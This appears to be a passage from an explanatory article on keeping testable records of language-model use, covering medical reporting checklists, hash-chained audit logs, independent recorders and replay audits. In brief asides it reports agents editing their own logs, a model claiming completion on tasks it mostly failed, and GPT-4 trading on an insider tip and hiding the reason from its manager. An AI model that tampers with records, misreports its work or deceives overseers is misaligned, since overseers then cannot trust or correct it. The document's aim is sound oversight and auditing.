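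MI-CLEAR-LLM is a short checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. The last column of the table gives the fields that *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) took from the original version and from a longer checklist, TRIPOD-LLM.

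| Field | Ojewale and colleagues | Binkyte and colleagues | Baltes and colleagues | Medical fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Yes | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Settings | Yes | Yes | Required if the researcher set them, otherwise recommended | Yes |
| Prompts | Templates, with users' prompts as hashes or summaries | Yes, with redactions | Required, except confidential material | Yes |
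| Raw outputs | Hashes or summaries | Yes | Recommended | No |
| Tool results | Tool settings | Yes, for agents | Recommended | No |
| Attempts | One event per request | Can omit exploratory use | Summary of how the prompts developed, recommended | Number of times the researchers ran each query |
| Human decisions | Approvals, with reasons | Edits to the output | Approvals given to agents, recommended | No |

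Baltes and colleagues come closest to proposing a testable record. They want the record to include the exact formatting of prompts as well as the words, and cite a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. But they require full logs only in studies of how people use AI tools, with exceptions for confidential material.

The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would help a bank investigate bad mortgage advice from its chatbot by showing which version was running that day, who had approved it and on what conditions. Their sample software saves hashes of the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, with at most a short preview, so an investigator would need a fuller log to read the full advice.

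The proposal from Binkyte and colleagues has a more serious gap. To keep the work manageable, it lets researchers leave out exploratory use that did not materially influence the results. But a researcher who tried 20 wordings and reported one could sincerely regard the other 19 as exploration. The sample record also identifies the model only as "LLaMA 3.1 (8B parameter family)", which isn't precise enough for someone to rerun the same model.

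For commercial models that may disappear, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends keeping full transcripts or a frozen set of representative outputs. Full transcripts are much better, because with a frozen set, the person whose work is in question decides which outputs are representative.

### How often researchers comply

Suh and colleagues checked 246 radiology studies published between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2024. All of them named the model, but far fewer gave the details needed to test the results.

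| Detail | Share of studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date the researchers used the model | 35.8% |
| Exact version | 27.6% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

The share of studies with full prompts fell from 51.6% before the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared in July 2024 to 30.3% afterwards. This doesn't show that checklists are useless or harmful, because the later group covers only about five months and many of those researchers had probably finished their experiments before the checklist existed.

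Compliance was better on some measures among 137 studies of chatbots that give health advice. According to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, 67.9% shared all their prompts and 47.4% shared all the chatbot's responses. But only one study described how the researchers had tested or developed their prompts, so readers of the others couldn't tell whether the published wording was a first attempt or the result of many revisions. A smaller review, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, found eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models.

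Journals could enforce these rules more strictly. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing version or setting as a reason for minor revisions, and rarely for rejection. That is reasonable if the authors still have the information, but they can't add it in revision if they never wrote it down. Journals would do better to publish the list of details they require before researchers begin their experiments.

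### Making changes visible

A complete record is of little use if someone can quietly edit it. Ojewale and colleagues make edits detectable with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, and $H$ is again a hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". The hashes in this invented example have four characters. Their software uses SHA-256, whose hashes are usually written with 64.

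| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email 211: "Not relevant" | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Email 212: "Relevant" | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Email 213: "Not relevant" | b904 | 2f6a |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Not relevant", anyone who recalculates its hash gets a different result, say 51d8, which doesn't match b904. If the forger replaces b904 with 51d8 in entry 2, entry 3 still lists b904 as the previous hash. Deleting entry 2 leaves the same kind of mismatch. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash as well.

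That takes a computer almost no time, so a chain that stays on the analyst's laptop offers little protection against tampering by the analyst. The analyst can fix this by giving the latest hash to someone else, for example by emailing it to the other side's lawyer every evening. The lawyer learns nothing about the emails from "2f6a", but can later show that the forged chain ends in a different hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an outside timestamping service for the same purpose.

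An outside copy also lets a checker detect entries deleted from the end of the chain. Recalculating the hashes isn't enough, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. A checker would notice the deletion only by knowing the last hash or the number of entries.

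Even a chain with outside copies can't show that an entry was true when the analyst wrote it. The harness that logged a temperature of zero without sending that setting could have recorded the false value in an intact chain. A chain also can't reveal an answer she never logged. It can't restore the original text after a change, so she also needs a backup.

### Who should write the log

The system under investigation shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Agents edited some of the Hugging Face trajectories. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading agents, treats any record the agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

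Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a separate recorder that can add entries but not change them. Another program can then write summaries for everyday use, and the original entries are still there if a summary leaves something out. Jarmak also lets an agent report only that its work is ready for checking, not that it is complete. In one set of tests, a model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an outside check, so a log that treated submission as success would have been wrong more than half the time.

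A record is better protected when the recorder is more separate from the system it records. A recorder inside the harness can share the harness's faults. A separate program that all requests pass through avoids many of those faults, but the company still controls both the program and the harness. Records from outside the company are stronger evidence. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent believes it has bought 3,000 shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. Even a carefully kept log of the agent's own would not have revealed the difference.

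People need this separation too. If the analyst's IT department runs the recorder, she can't remove an awkward answer from the log without help, but she could still use an AI on her own phone, which the recorder wouldn't capture.

### The replay audit

Ren and colleagues propose a practical test of whether a record is good enough. It has four steps.

1. The auditor picks a sample of decisions from the log.
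2. The auditor reruns each one with the recorded inputs, model version and settings.
3. The auditor counts how often the new decision matches the recorded one.
4. The auditor explains each mismatch from the records, without consulting the agent's account of why it acted.

The auditor should choose the sample at random, since a company could otherwise offer its tidiest decisions. The expected number of matches depends on how variable the decisions are. If there are two possible answers and the recorded one came from a process that gives one of them with probability $p$, a single rerun matches with probability

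$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For $p = 0.99$ this is about 98%, but for $p = 0.65$ it is only about 55%. Suppose the auditor samples 40 pump emails, of which 36 are clear cases with $p = 0.99$ and four are borderline with $p = 0.65$. Even an accurate and complete record should produce only about 37 or 38 matches. If only 25 match, the auditor should look for a changed snapshot, a different setting or something missing from the context.

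The auditor leaves out the agent's account because it can be false. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, usually traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. An auditor who asked the agent to explain a mismatch might get another invented reason.

A match also doesn't prove that the answer was right. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which small models gave almost perfectly repeatable answers but were right only 20% to 42% of the time. In the Nvidia example, the agent bought shares because of a fake headline, "NVDA upgraded". Rerunning the decision with the saved headline would probably produce the same purchase and so hide the fault. The auditor would find the fault by comparing the saved headline with the original news feed, which never carried it, and could then rerun the decision without the headline.

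For now the replay audit is mostly a proposal. Ren and colleagues looked for studies of trading agents that recorded five things: time-stamped inputs, the stated reasoning, the link from each order to the intention behind it, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the best recorded three. One person coded the studies, often from summaries, so a few of these judgements may be wrong.

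Someone who keeps a smaller record can run a simple version of this test before any dispute. The analyst could ask a colleague to pick five entries and rebuild exactly what the assistant received, using only her files. If the colleague has to ask which chat an email was in, the record needs a field that identifies the chat.

### Cost, privacy and candour

Storage is rarely the main burden. The full requests and responses for 400 short emails would take up a few megabytes. Agents need more care, because the harness usually sends the earlier steps to the model again each time. An agent that takes 1,000 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each one produces about a million tokens of new text, but saving the whole context at every step would store about 500 million. The record only needs what each step added, along with anything the harness removed or summarised.

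The larger burden is the time people spend keeping the record. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, another medical checklist. Binkyte and colleagues accept that their own scheme could become a burden without automation. A recorder that saves requests automatically removes much of the work, but people still have to write down their own views and check that the recorder is running. Even this may not be worth the effort for a minor conclusion that anyone can check.

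Privacy is a stronger objection, because a testable record copies every email into a second place, where someone could steal it or read it without permission. Redacting sensitive parts makes the record safer to share but harder to test. If the analyst removes names from email 212, a rerun uses a different input, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

She can deal with this by keeping two copies, a redacted one for the challenger and a full one that a trusted third party holds under seal. The full copy's hash goes in the chain to show that nobody has swapped it. Binkyte and colleagues propose a similar tiered arrangement, in which a reviewer sees the settings and hashes and a trusted auditor sees redacted logs. Sealing the full copy reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it, because the copy still has to be stored somewhere. Short answers such as "Relevant", like short system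 prompts, also need a secret random string added before hashing, or anyone could work them out from the hash by guessing.

Limited retention means deleting the text after a set period, for example when the time for bringing a claim has passed. If the chain contains the text itself, deleting the text makes that entry impossible to verify. The analyst can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. She can then delete the text and still show that the remaining entries are intact. She must set the schedule in advance and suspend it once she expects a lawsuit, or the deletion may look like an attempt to hide something.

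Lawyers also worry that a detailed log may reveal their strategy to the other side. A sealed deposit keeps the log safe while a judge decides whether it is privileged, meaning legally protected from disclosure. It also helps to log an expert's searches separately from the lawyers' drafting. Otherwise, when the other side requests the expert's prompts, the two sides end up arguing over every page.

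Logging may also make people less candid. An analyst who expects an opponent to read every prompt may not type a sensible question like "What is the worst email for us here?" She may also move her drafting to her phone, which leaves a worse record. Binkyte and colleagues point to evidence that people who admit to using AI lose some of their readers' trust, which gives people another reason not to disclose it. Ojewale and colleagues warn that employers could use logs to watch their staff, and want a record of everyone who opens them. They also call for experiments on whether audit trails change behaviour, so the size of the effect is still unclear.

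A reasonable compromise is to log every run on the real evidence, even those the analyst regards as trials, but not general drafting. She could test wordings on invented emails without recording them, because she can't learn from those tests which wording gives the company the answer it wants.
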